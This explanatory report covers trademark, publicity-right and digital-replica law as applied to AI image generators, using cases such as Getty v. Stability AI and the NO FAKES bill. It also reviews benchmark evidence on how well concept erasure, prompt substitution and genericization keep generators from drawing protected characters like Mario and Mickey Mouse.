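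The Supreme Court narrowed the *Rogers* defense in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), a dispute over a dog toy called Bad Spaniels that imitated a whiskey bottle. It held that the defense doesn't apply when the defendant uses the mark as a trademark for its own goods. Courts then apply the ordinary test for likelihood of confusion, though a parody may still make confusion less likely. A games company that adopted a generated Mario as its mascot could not use the *Rogers* defense.

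Another Supreme Court decision, *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), prevents companies from using trademark law to extend copyright protection indefinitely. Dastar had copied a television series whose copyright had expired and sold it as its own. The Court held that the "origin" of goods means the company that produced the physical goods, not whoever created the ideas or expression in them. Nintendo therefore couldn't bring a trademark claim just because a generated picture of Mario doesn't credit the artists who designed him.

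The 1928 version of Mickey Mouse entered the American public domain in 2024, so anyone there can draw him, but trademark law still bars using him as a brand in a way that suggests Disney's approval. If raters prefer a more familiar later Mickey, tuning might make a generator add features from that version when a user asks for the 1928 one. The picture may then infringe the copyright in the later version, even though the request was lawful.

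Artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* also brought trademark claims, suing Midjourney for false endorsement and for imitating their trade dress, the distinctive look of a product. The judge allowed the claims to proceed in 2024 and left the question of confusion for a later stage, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024).

### Getty's watermarks

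An English court has ruled on trademarks in generated pictures, in a case the photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI. Stability's model, Stable Diffusion, had sometimes reproduced Getty's watermarks in its images. By trial, Getty had dropped its copyright claims about outputs. It had also dropped its claims about training because it lacked evidence that any of the training took place in the United Kingdom. The remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

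On November 4, 2025, the High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's works. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, the judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloaded model could count as one. But she found that the finished model did not store or reproduce Getty's works and never had. That finding is hard to reconcile with the near copies that Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion v1.4, although they tested a small, deliberately chosen group of images.

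Getty won a small part of its trademark claim, over isolated past examples of iStock watermarks and, for version 2.1, Getty Images watermarks (CMS). The judge held Stability responsible, rather than the users who typed the prompts, because Stability controlled the model's training data, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI*. She rejected Getty's broader claim based on its marks' reputation. Mondaq adds that a claim of this kind needs evidence about particular model versions and realistic prompts.

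The judge let Getty appeal on copyright but refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks (Popple and Acton, 2026). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in late 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court won't decide whether outputs infringe, since Getty gave up that claim.

Preference tuning probably makes watermarks rarer and protected characters more faithful to the originals. Few raters would choose a picture with a gray logo across the middle, but a rater is likely to see the M on Mario's cap as a sign that he is well drawn.

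### One plumber in three places

Suppose the owner of a small American plumbing firm asks a commercial image generator for "a video game plumber" and gets a picture of Mario. The owner first looks at it at home, then puts it in an advertisement, and finally prints it on T-shirts to sell.

| Use | Copyright | Trademark |
|---|---|---|
| On a private screen | A copy exists, but the owner has a plausible fair use argument | The owner isn't using the mark in commerce |
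| In an advertisement | Probably infringes | Likely claims for confusion over sponsorship and for dilution |
| On T-shirts | Almost certainly infringes | Strongest case for confusion, since Nintendo licenses similar products |

A picture of Mario that a user generates and keeps at home is still a copy, because the right to reproduce a work doesn't depend on an audience. The user can argue that private viewing is fair use and doesn't harm Nintendo's sales. The company that runs the generator can't rely as easily on the private setting, because it charged the user for the service and made the picture on its own computers. Under the studios' theory, the company is itself a direct infringer. The user's prompt never mentioned Mario, which supports that theory.

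The advertisement makes the owner's position much worse because it displays the character to the public to sell something. His belief that the generator had invented the character is no defense. Customers might assume that Nintendo had sponsored the firm. Confusion is less likely because pipe repair is far from video games, but dilution doesn't require confusion. *Rogers* would probably not protect an advertisement for plumbing, and certainly not if Mario became the firm's logo.

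The picture on the T-shirts competes directly with licensed clothing, so a fair use defense is very unlikely to succeed. If Mario is only a decoration, the owner could argue that the shirt is an expressive work and that he isn't using Mario as his own brand. Courts may disagree about how much that argument helps him under trademark law, and it wouldn't answer the copyright claim. Nintendo could also try to hold the generator's operator liable for the shirts, but under *Cox* it would have to show that the operator encouraged such uses, or rely on vicarious liability.

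Tuning affects only the first step, the chance that the prompt produces Mario. Most users who get him will recognize him and can ask for another picture. A less famous character is riskier for a careful user, who may print it without recognizing it, but raters are also less likely to recognize and reward it.

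## When a generated likeness violates a person's rights

Copyright does not protect a person's face. If a generator draws a famous actor, the actor's main protection in the United States is the right of publicity, which varies by state. Federal law also forbids advertising that falsely suggests a person's endorsement. Newer laws cover digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a person's face or voice, and some apply even when nothing is being sold.

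Under most of these laws, whether a generated likeness violates a person's rights depends on how someone uses it. A generated picture of an actor usually violates no law until someone publishes it or uses it in business, whereas a picture of Mario is a copy as soon as it exists. Even if tuning made famous faces twice as common in generated pictures, the number of violations would still depend on what people did with the pictures.

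### What counts as someone's identity

A photographer usually owns the copyright in a portrait, while the person in it controls commercial uses of their face. If a generator produces a near copy of a publicity photograph of the actor Daniel Craig, the photographer could have a copyright claim. Craig could also have a right-of-publicity claim if the picture appeared in an advertisement. If the generator instead draws Craig in a pose that no photograph shows, only Craig is likely to have a claim.

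A person's identity includes their voice as well as their face. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the singer Bette Midler had declined to perform in a car commercial, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backup singers and told her to imitate Midler's recording. The agency had a license for the song, and the commercial didn't use Midler's name or picture. The Ninth Circuit still let her sue, holding that an advertiser may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product.

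Four years later, in *White v. Samsung*, the same court went further. Samsung's advertisement showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the television show where Vanna White turned the letters. The court ruled that the robot wasn't White's "likeness" under California's statute but allowed a claim under the state's judge-made law because viewers could tell whom the robot represented. Judge Alex Kozinski objected that this gave celebrities control over anything that reminds the public of them.

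People could recognize White in the robot from its costume and setting, much as they recognize Mario from his cap and overalls. A generator could likewise evoke a performer without drawing the right face, and a face-recognition test, like the one Alper and colleagues used, would miss the likeness.

An actor's rights are also separate from the studio's. In *Wendt v. Host* (1997), a company had licensed the characters of the sitcom *Cheers* for airport bars and installed robots that resembled two of them. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the actors who played those characters could still take their claims to a jury. Generating an image of Craig as James Bond may therefore require permission from both the films' owners and Craig.

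### Where free speech limits the right

Newspapers, biographers and satirists also use people's identities, often for profit, so courts have to reconcile the right of publicity with the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has done so only once, in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977). An Ohio television station had broadcast the entire 15-second act of Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, on its news program. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not protect the station, mainly because people who could watch the whole act on television had less reason to pay to see it. A still picture of an actor shows much less than a whole performance, but a generated scene in which the actor appears to perform comes closer to one.

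The California Supreme Court set out a more widely useful test in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001). The artist Gary Saderup had sold prints and T-shirts that reproduced his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether he had added enough creative expression to transform the drawing into something more than a celebrity likeness. It found that he had not, despite his evident skill, because the drawing was a literal depiction whose value came mainly from the Stooges' fame.

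Two years after *Saderup*, the same court protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains. In 2013, however, the Ninth Circuit ruled against Electronic Arts, whose football video game showed realistic versions of college athletes playing football. Users' ability to alter the athletes' appearance did not change the court's decision.

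If raters reward the most recognizable version of a famous face, tuning should make a generator draw it more literally, which would weaken a defense under *Saderup*. Raters may not do this, since the participants in Mannering and colleagues' experiment didn't clearly prefer familiar faces.

### An actor nobody asked for

Suppose a watch shop owner enters the prompt "a British secret agent in a tuxedo", gets a picture of a man who looks like Daniel Craig, and puts it in an advertisement.

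If customers recognize Craig in the picture, the advertisement uses his identity even though the prompt didn't mention him. But a man who only has a similar jaw and blue eyes, or who blends the features of several actors, may not represent anyone in particular. Face-recognition software can't settle whether the picture identifies Craig, because its scores only roughly match human judgments of resemblance.

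Accidents of this kind are probably less common with actors than with characters. In Sony's test, prompts that described a subject without naming it produced recognizable superheroes far more often than recognizable celebrities. But the prompt for a secret agent may be riskier than those descriptions because it suggests a famous role that only a few actors have played.

Nobody chose Craig, which matters to some claims. California's statute applies only to someone who knowingly uses another person's likeness, so a shop owner who didn't recognize him has a good defense. The judge-made right has no such requirement, although the imitation in *Midler* was deliberate. If Craig complains and the owner keeps running the advertisement, the owner can no longer claim ignorance.

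Craig could also sue for false endorsement under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. He would have to show that the advertisement was likely to make customers think he had approved it, but he would not have to show that the owner intended this. The singer Tom Waits won such a claim in 1992 over a sound-alike in a snack commercial. Actors often endorse watches, so customers could plausibly think Craig had approved this advertisement.

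The shop owner, the image service and the company that made the model did different things, and their legal risks differ accordingly:

- **The user** chose to put the picture in an advertisement. That is the clearest commercial use of Craig's identity and the easiest to connect to false endorsement.
- **The service** delivered the picture to a paying customer. Craig could argue that his face was part of the product, but the service neither advertised with it nor knew that it would appear. Putting the picture in a public gallery that attracts subscribers would give him a stronger argument.
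- **The model's maker** may have only trained the model and released its weights. It made no statement to the watch shop's customers, so a claim for false endorsement fits badly, and it did not use Craig in particular to sell anything.

Preference tuning changes the maker's legal position little if the maker only followed its users' votes. If its own tests showed that tuning made generic prompts produce a certain actor, and it then advertised the model with those pictures, it would be knowingly using the actor's likeness commercially. Without such advertising, an actor has a weaker claim against the maker than a studio has when a model adds Mario unprompted.

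### Rulings on cloned voices

Three 2025 rulings apply these ideas to AI-generated voices. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two New York voice actors alleged that Lovo, a California company, used recordings they had made for other purposes to create synthetic voices and sold them under invented names. In July 2025, a federal judge allowed claims under New York's civil rights and consumer protection laws to proceed. A synthetic voice could therefore violate the state's law on the use of people's voices even if the company selling it hides the actor's name.

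The judge dismissed the actors' Lanham Act claims because Lovo sold their voices as a product and didn't use them to suggest who had endorsed it. Similarly, a generator that draws a new picture of an obscure actor might use that person's identity without suggesting an endorsement. The judge also held that copyright doesn't protect a voice itself, so a new recording that merely sounds like an actor doesn't infringe the copyright in an earlier recording.

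In August 2025 a court in Berlin ordered the owner of a YouTube channel to pay €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis in German. Two of the channel's videos used an AI-generated voice that sounded like Lehmann's. The videos were political satire, but they did not satirize Lehmann, and the court ruled that their satirical purpose did not justify using his voice.

In September 2025, the Bombay High Court issued an interim order protecting the singer Asha Bhosle. It said that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's, without the celebrity's permission, violates the celebrity's rights. This goes further than most American law, but the order is not final, and the tool specifically offered Bhosle's voice. None of the three cases involved a generator that produced a famous person's likeness when the user hadn't asked for it.

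### What the newer laws cover

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended the state's existing protection to voices, including simulated ones. California has had a separate rule on digital replicas of dead people since January 2025. The table compares these laws and New York's with two pending bills, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) and the Danish bill described in Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

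| Law or bill | Who has the right | Knowledge required | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Everyone, with protection after death | To publish a voice or likeness knowing that the person did not authorize it | News, criticism, satire, parody and portrayals of people as themselves, as far as the First Amendment protects them |
| California, living people | Everyone, against use in products or advertising | Knowing use | News, public affairs, sports and political campaigns |
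| California, replicas of the dead | People whose identity had commercial value when they died, for 70 years | None stated | News, criticism, satire, parody, documentary and biography |
| New York, living people | Everyone, against use in advertising or trade | None for ordinary damages, but knowing use for punitive damages | News and many artistic works, under court decisions |
| NO FAKES bill | Everyone, living or dead | Actual knowledge or willful avoidance, or a notice or court order for platforms that host users' posts | News, documentary, biography, criticism, satire, parody and fleeting uses |
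| Danish bill | Everyone | Depends on consent | Satire, parody and political or social criticism, unless it is seriously dangerous misinformation |

The ELVIS Act also covers tools, but only those whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. A general image generator should fall outside that rule even if it occasionally produces an actor's likeness that the user didn't request.

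California also won't enforce a contract that lets a producer replace a performer's own work with a digital replica if the contract doesn't give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

New York law has a separate section on replicas of dead performers, which the state strengthened in December 2025. A second law from the same month requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", generated figures whom viewers wouldn't recognize as any real performer. The owner may need Craig's permission if the man in the watch advertisement looks like Craig, or may instead have to disclose that the man is synthetic if he looks like no one in particular.

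### How the federal bill would treat the watch advertisement

Senator Chris Coons introduced the current NO FAKES bill in May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that its supporters include Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology companies. The bill was not yet law on November 21, when the head of Creative Artists Agency, a large talent agency, urged Congress to pass it (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

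The bill would give each person the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or appearance. A replica must be "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as that person, which excludes a cartoon of Craig or a robot like the one in *White*. The bill covers making a replica available to the public, not generating one, so the watch shop's owner would not violate it by looking at the picture privately.

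The committee's version added a rule about accidental resemblance, which is relevant to prompts that don't name the person. Someone who publishes a replica isn't liable if the resemblance is "purely coincidental", unless the real person has achieved public recognition and their likeness has commercial value. Craig meets both conditions, so coincidence would not excuse the advertisement.

The owner would still be liable only if they knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that the picture was an unauthorized replica. An owner who honestly didn't recognize Craig would not be liable at first, and could avoid liability after learning the truth by removing the picture as soon as feasible. A retailer that kept using it would owe at least $25,000 for each work containing the replica, and an individual would owe at least $5,000.

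Under the coincidence rule, extraction studies could become legal evidence in cases involving people who aren't famous. A generated face may resemble a stranger by chance, but the resemblance is arguably not a coincidence if the generator learned the face from dozens of photographs of that person. Comparing the face with the training data could help a court decide which happened.

Companies that offer image generators would not be liable for replicas that users publish unless the product is mainly designed to make unauthorized replicas of "specifically identified" people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. Tuning on votes doesn't select a particular person, so a general generator tuned this way should keep this protection. A LoRA model trained to draw only Craig, without his permission, probably would not be protected.

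That protection applies to offering the tool. A service that displayed a picture of Craig in its own gallery would be publishing a replica. Its liability could depend on what it knew about the picture or, if the law treated the gallery as a site for users' posts, on whether Craig had sent a notice. Knowing that tuning had made famous faces more common would probably not be enough, because the bill requires knowledge about the particular material.

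The right would last for 10 years after death, and heirs who kept using the likeness publicly could renew it for up to 70. The bill would override some state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but not state laws that existed by January 2, 2025. It would therefore preserve the ELVIS Act and California's rule on dead people's likenesses. New York's changes came later, so the bill might displace part of them.

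### Denmark's bill

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on October 8, 2026, that would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hoped it would take effect at the New Year. The bill would protect everyone, and would also protect performers against imitations of their performances. An earlier draft explicitly included foreign nationals, so an actor like Craig could have relied on it.

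The bill would place this protection in copyright law. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) calls this a significant departure from the European tradition, which treats a person's voice and image as personality rights that can't be transferred and serve mainly as a defense against misuse. In January, the European Parliament's research service described a draft of the bill under which protection would last for 50 years after death (EPRS, 2026).

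EPRS explains that the draft was meant to give people a legal basis for using the removal procedures in the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content. It therefore mainly targets posts and the platforms that host them. Like the American bill, it would do little about a picture of an actor that stays on a user's computer.

### Would broad rights chill satire, news and biography?

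Critics of these bills worry that powerful people will use the rights they create to remove lawful speech, though they rarely defend fake endorsements. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that NO FAKES would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt also raised First Amendment concerns before the committee's unanimous vote, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

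Supporters can point to the bill's exceptions for news, biography and satire, and to a new procedure for contesting removals. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* explains that open-internet groups had criticized earlier drafts for lacking such a procedure. Supporters also think having no such law would be worse. In *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, Rønde (2026) argues that people shouldn't lose control of their identities just because technology has made impersonation easy and convincing.

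The exceptions would probably protect a satirist whose case reached court. The procedure for removing posts offers less protection, because it requires more of the person who posted a video than of the person who wants it removed. A complaint needs only an electronic signature and a statement of good faith. To contest the removal, the poster must sign on paper before a notary and explain, under penalty of perjury, why the video is lawful. Even then, the platform doesn't have to restore the video, and if it does, it must first wait at least 14 days, by which time a joke about the week's news may no longer be relevant.

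Platforms would also have a financial reason to remove doubtful material, because one that made no good-faith effort to follow the rules could owe up to $750,000 per work. To deter abuse, the bill would make the sender of a knowingly false complaint owe at least $25,000, and this would include anyone who failed to consider the exceptions in good faith. But a satirist would have to sue to collect, and few people would do that over one video.

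In 2018 a California appeals court rejected a lawsuit by the actress Olivia de Havilland over a television drama in which another actress played her without her permission. The NO FAKES bill would not affect such a portrayal, because a human performer isn't a digital replica. A filmmaker who generated de Havilland's own face could rely on the bill's exception for biography only if the film did not give the false impression that she had taken part. A label could help correct that impression, but under the bill, disclosing the use of AI is not a defense by itself.

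In Denmark, the argument centers on a provision that would remove satire's protection if it were seriously dangerous misinformation. The think tank Justitia warned that "misinformation" has no clear definition in Danish law and that the rule could create uncertainty for satire and criticism of those in power. A member of parliament put this concern to the minister in Kulturudvalget's *Spørgsmål 29*. Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and would leave it to the courts. Someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she told B.T. that such a video felt like a violation even if it was marked as satire.

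Under both bills, whether a likeness is lawful depends on its context. The same realistic picture of a politician could be lawful in a satirical video and unlawful in an advertisement. Raters and reward models receive only a prompt and an image, so even a rater who knew the law could seldom tell whether a likeness would violate anyone's rights.

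## How well concept erasure and other safeguards work

Concept erasure edits a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen character, person or style. Other safeguards change the prompt, steer the denoising steps, check the finished image or license the character, all without changing the model's weights. In tests on open generators, several of these methods removed most of the characters that prompts named, but they work less reliably when a prompt only describes the character. Few tests measure how much a safeguard lowers the scores that preference tuning tries to raise, and a developer who tunes on those scores could unintentionally undo the safeguard.

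### Two ways to edit the weights

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method from 2023, trains a copy of the generator to move away from a concept. To erase Mickey Mouse, the original model makes two noise predictions for the same partly denoised image, one with the prompt "Mickey Mouse" and one with no prompt. The difference between them is the direction in which the name pushes the picture. The copy learns to go the other way:

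target = ε₀(x) − η × [ε₀(x, "Mickey Mouse") − ε₀(x)]

Here x is the partly denoised image, ε₀ is the original model's noise prediction, and η sets how far the target moves away from the prediction for the name. Training reduces the squared difference between the target and the copy's own prediction for "Mickey Mouse". If η is 1 and the original model predicts 0.2 at some point in the picture without a prompt and 0.5 with the name, the target there is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. The method reverses the sign of classifier-free guidance and trains the effect into the weights. It requires no pictures of Mickey, because the original model can generate the partly denoised images.

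Unified Concept Editing (UCE) requires no gradual training. It changes only the cross-attention layers, where the denoising network uses the prompt. In these layers, matrices convert the prompt's text vectors into numbers that influence the picture. UCE replaces each such matrix, W₀, with a new one, W, that treats "Mickey Mouse" as if it were a harmless substitute such as "mouse". It chooses W to make this sum as small as possible:

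‖W c_Mickey − W₀ c_mouse‖² + Σ ‖W c_j − W₀ c_j‖²

Each c is a text vector, and the vectors c_j belong to concepts the developer wants to keep. The first term sends Mickey's name to the old output for "mouse", and the sum holds the other concepts in place. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

W = W₀ (c_mouse c_Mickeyᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ) (c_Mickey c_Mickeyᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

In practice, a small extra term makes the last bracket invertible. The text vectors in Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 768 dimensions, so W can satisfy at most 768 independent constraints exactly. Beyond that limit, erasing another name means satisfying some other constraint less exactly.

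### Erasing one cartoon mouse

After the UCE edit, the prompt "Mickey Mouse riding a bicycle" should produce an ordinary mouse on a bicycle. ESD doesn't specify a substitute, so a model edited with it may not produce a mouse at all.

A description such as "a cartoon mouse with round black ears, red shorts and white gloves" has different text vectors from the name. In a simplified version of UCE, which redirects one name and otherwise changes the matrix as little as possible, any other vector c moves by a fraction of Mickey's own shift:

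fraction = (c_Mickey · c) / (c_Mickey · c_Mickey)

If a description overlaps with Mickey's name by 20%, it moves only 20% as far as the name does, and the generator may still draw Mickey. If Minnie Mouse's name overlaps with his by 60%, it moves 60% as far, although nobody asked to erase her. The developer can add Minnie to the concepts to keep, but can't list every cartoon mouse that a children's author might invent.

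Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, use Minnie as their example of this damage. They take the 100 dictionary words closest to each erased concept and check whether the generator can still draw them. Other tests are less demanding. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), for example, erases Mickey, Snoopy and SpongeBob, then checks for damage by testing Pikachu, a dog and a legislator. None of these three looks much like Mickey, so even a perfect result would be little evidence that the generator can still draw other cartoon mice.

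*A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) tested the erasure of Mario on 1,000 images made from prompts of varying complexity, and used another 1,000 prompts to check 10 other characters, including Batman and Mickey. Mario stayed clearly recognizable in the examples from ESD and two other methods that erase a concept by its keyword. He became unrecognizable when the researchers trained the erasure on 20 varied sets of prompts instead of the name alone. This suggests that developers should erase descriptions of a character along with its name.

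### What the benchmarks found

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, compared five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities and 30 brand logos. They prompted each edited generator with the concept's name and with descriptions that omitted the name, then used automatic classifiers to check the images. The table shows how often the concept still appeared in images from Stable Diffusion v1.4. MACE combines a closed-form edit like UCE's with further training.

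| Concept and prompt | Original | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, by name | 94.3% | 10.3% | 17.4% | 1.4% |
| Objects, long description | 76.8% | 38.3% | 26.2% | 29.5% |
| Celebrities, by name | 89.7% | 3.2% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Celebrities, long description | 7.5% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Logos, by name | 42.7% | 9.9% | 6.4% | 10.2% |
| Logos, long description | 15.8% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |

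The benchmark has no fictional characters. Erasure probably works on famous characters more as it does on objects and logos than on celebrities, because a description can identify Mickey Mouse but rarely identifies an actor. For logos, erasure removed at least three-quarters of appearances when prompts used the name, but only about a third when prompts used a description. This weakness is relevant here because preference tuning matters most for prompts that don't name the character.

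Damage to similar concepts varied by erasure method. The original generator drew objects similar to the erased one correctly 94.5% of the time, compared with 74.6% after erasure with ESD, 79.4% with MACE and 86.0% with UCE. For similar celebrities, the rate fell from 82.2% to 68.6% with ESD, barely changed with UCE, and rose to 89.5% with MACE. Erasing one celebrity should not make a generator better at drawing another, so small differences in these figures deserve little weight.

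Image quality, measured by FID (lower is better), mostly held up or improved. For celebrities, these three methods reduced FID from 130 to between 84 and 120. But Wei and colleagues compared the generated images with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so a generator that replaces celebrity portraits with ordinary scenes could improve its FID without making pictures that people like more.

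Developers of a commercial service would need to erase thousands of characters and people, far more than current tests cover. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) tests celebrities, styles, and objects or characters separately, with 100 concepts erased and 100 retained in each group. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4. A detector still recognized them in 0.1% of images after erasure with UCE, 4.2% with MACE and 14.4% with ESD.

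### Whether later tuning brings a character back

People who try to recover an erased concept often succeed. For preference tuning, it matters more whether the concept returns when nobody is trying to recover it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this by further training the edited generators on pictures of celebrities they had not erased. In a separate test, they erased Iron Man and then trained on other material from the same domain. The table shows how often the erased subjects appeared.

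| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Iron Man, before | Iron Man, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69.3% | 0% | 36.7% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary further training almost completely reversed ESD's erasure of the celebrities but barely affected UCE's. The Iron Man figures are less certain, with margins of error of several percentage points or more, but he reappeared with six of the seven methods tested, all except UCE.

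The researchers explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model. Further training changes the weights in certain directions, and if these overlap at all with the directions erasure depends on, some of the concept returns. They also found that an erased object could appear when the prompt asked for something else. One generator that had lost the ability to draw cars produced one when the prompt asked for an airplane. A character could presumably reappear in the same way for a user who never named it.

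This was ordinary training on pictures, not preference tuning. No one appears to have erased a character, tuned the generator on preferences and published how often the character came back. Preference tuning might well undo erasure more than ordinary training does, because the reward can favor the erased character directly. When a prompt names Mickey Mouse, a reward model should score a good picture of him above one of an ordinary mouse, so tuning would reward the generator for drawing him again.

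Suppose that after erasure, 1% of the images generated from prompts naming Mickey still show him, and the reward model scores him half a point above the substitute. By the formula in the first section, the ideal tuned model draws him 3% of the time if β is 0.5 and 60% if β is 0.1. If erasure leaves no chance of drawing him, reinforcement learning can't make the model draw him again, though DPO on other generators' pictures of him might.

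A developer can avoid much of this risk by erasing characters after preference tuning, or by removing prompts and pictures of erased characters from the preference data. Neither measure helps once the developer releases the weights, because anyone can then train the model further.

### Replacing the character with a generic one

Some safeguards change the generator's input each time someone uses it. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Erase but Preserve*, replace an animated character with a substitute that has a similar outline but different details. "Mouse" is a natural substitute for Mickey, but many characters have no obvious equivalent, so the researchers compute one.

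The substitute is an invented word whose text vector is trained toward two goals. The first is to make the substitute's blurred outline match the character's, so that the new figure fits into the scene. The second is to make the generator reconstruct the details of a reference picture of the character poorly when given the invented word. During generation, the method waits until the layout has settled, then replaces the character's name with the invented word's vector.

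In a test of 80 characters, with 100 images of each, a vision-language model recognized the character in 66.9% of ordinary images from Stable Diffusion v1.4, 11.1% of images made with a negative prompt, and 6.0% of images made with the substitute. Substitution also worked on newer models, with recognition rates of 5.6% for SDXL and 7.9% for Z-Image, which uses flow matching. Making the swap at the first denoising step reduced recognition further, to 3.0%, but changed the scene much more.

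In the same study, replacing generic substitutes such as "toy" with closer ones inside methods that edit the weights lowered recognition from 36.0% to 13.6% with a version of ESD and from 9.6% to 7.2% with UCE. With MACE, recognition rose from 9.0% to 17.5%, so a closer substitute isn't always safer.

The method only looks for words on a prepared list, so "a video game plumber" would pass through unchanged unless the list included that phrase. The substitute also deliberately keeps the character's outline. A vision-language model may no longer recognize Mickey, but a court could still find that a mouse with his ears and proportions is substantially similar to him.

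### Choosing the least original image

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, don't need to know what to remove from the picture. Their method, genericization, generates several images for a prompt and delivers the one that is most like the others. It calculates each image's average distance from the rest, using CLIP's numerical description of the images:

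originality of image i = average of d(i, j) over all other images j

For the prompt "a mustachioed character", most designs share little with Mario beyond the mustache, so a picture with his red cap and blue overalls stands out and gets a high score. Copyright law similarly gives stronger protection to a distinctive character than to a stock figure.

The method fails if the generator draws Mario too often. Suppose two Marios are 0.1 apart, two anonymous plumbers are 0.5 apart, and a Mario and an anonymous plumber are 0.6 apart. If two of 20 images show Mario, each Mario has an originality score of 0.57 and each anonymous plumber 0.51, so the method delivers the lowest-scoring image, an anonymous plumber. If eight show Mario, the scores are 0.42 and 0.54, and the method delivers Mario. These distances are invented, but Chiba-Okabe and Su found a real case with "Italian plumber", a phrase that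 SDXL strongly associates with Mario. If preference tuning raised Mario's share of the images from 10% to 40%, the safeguard could start selecting him.

Their method, PREGen, therefore combines genericization with the prompt rewriting and negative prompts that He and colleagues tested. A language model removes references to the character and writes 20 variations of the prompt. The generator makes one image for each, and PREGen delivers the least original. The table shows how many of the same 50 characters appeared, averaged over three runs.

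| Generator and prompt | No safeguard | Rewriting and negative prompt | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5, name | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| PixArt-α, name | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| SDXL, name | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Playground v2.5, description | 13.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| PixArt-α, description | 13.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SDXL, description | 13.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

When the prompt named the character, PREGen cut the remaining cases by at least half. Some of the differences are based on very few images. For example, the SDXL results with names correspond to four characters across three runs with the older method and one with PREGen. Like He and colleagues' test, this test assumes that the system knows which character to put in the negative prompt.

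PREGen's images fit the general idea of each character about as well as the older method's, but they may follow the details of the prompt less closely. PREGen also generates 20 images for each one it delivers. A company that already delivers the highest-reward image out of 20 would have to choose between that rule and PREGen's, or apply the reward only to the less original images.

### Asking the generator to be original

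Adding instructions to the prompt is a safeguard that takes less work. In *Safer Prompts*, Reißinger, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion 2 with 67 training captions that had already produced close matches to training pictures. They generated 75 images for each version of each caption and counted those whose CLIP similarity to a training picture exceeded 0.85.

With the plain caption, 41.4% of images exceeded that threshold. Adding a sentence that said the image must not include known characters or copyrighted material reduced this only to 34.9%. A detailed request for an original, non-infringing picture reduced it to 20.4%. The most effective prompt, at 9.6%, used chain-of-thought instructions, which list steps such as adding novel elements and checking that nothing copies an existing design.

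Stable Diffusion 2 can't carry out such steps, because its text encoder only turns the words into numbers. The longer prompt may work mainly by weakening the caption's influence. If so, a generator that follows instructions better could respond quite differently.

Sarna and colleagues tested similar prompts on 50 characters and had people judge whether each image infringed copyright. Asking for an original design with different colors and clothing reduced infringement by 85% on Stable Diffusion 2, even though the prompt still named the character, but by only 8% on Stable Diffusion 3. For Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt, the researchers had to combine the instructions with rewriting and a negative prompt to reduce infringement by about 98%. Some characters, such as Pikachu, remained recognizable in new clothes and colors, but Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, did not.

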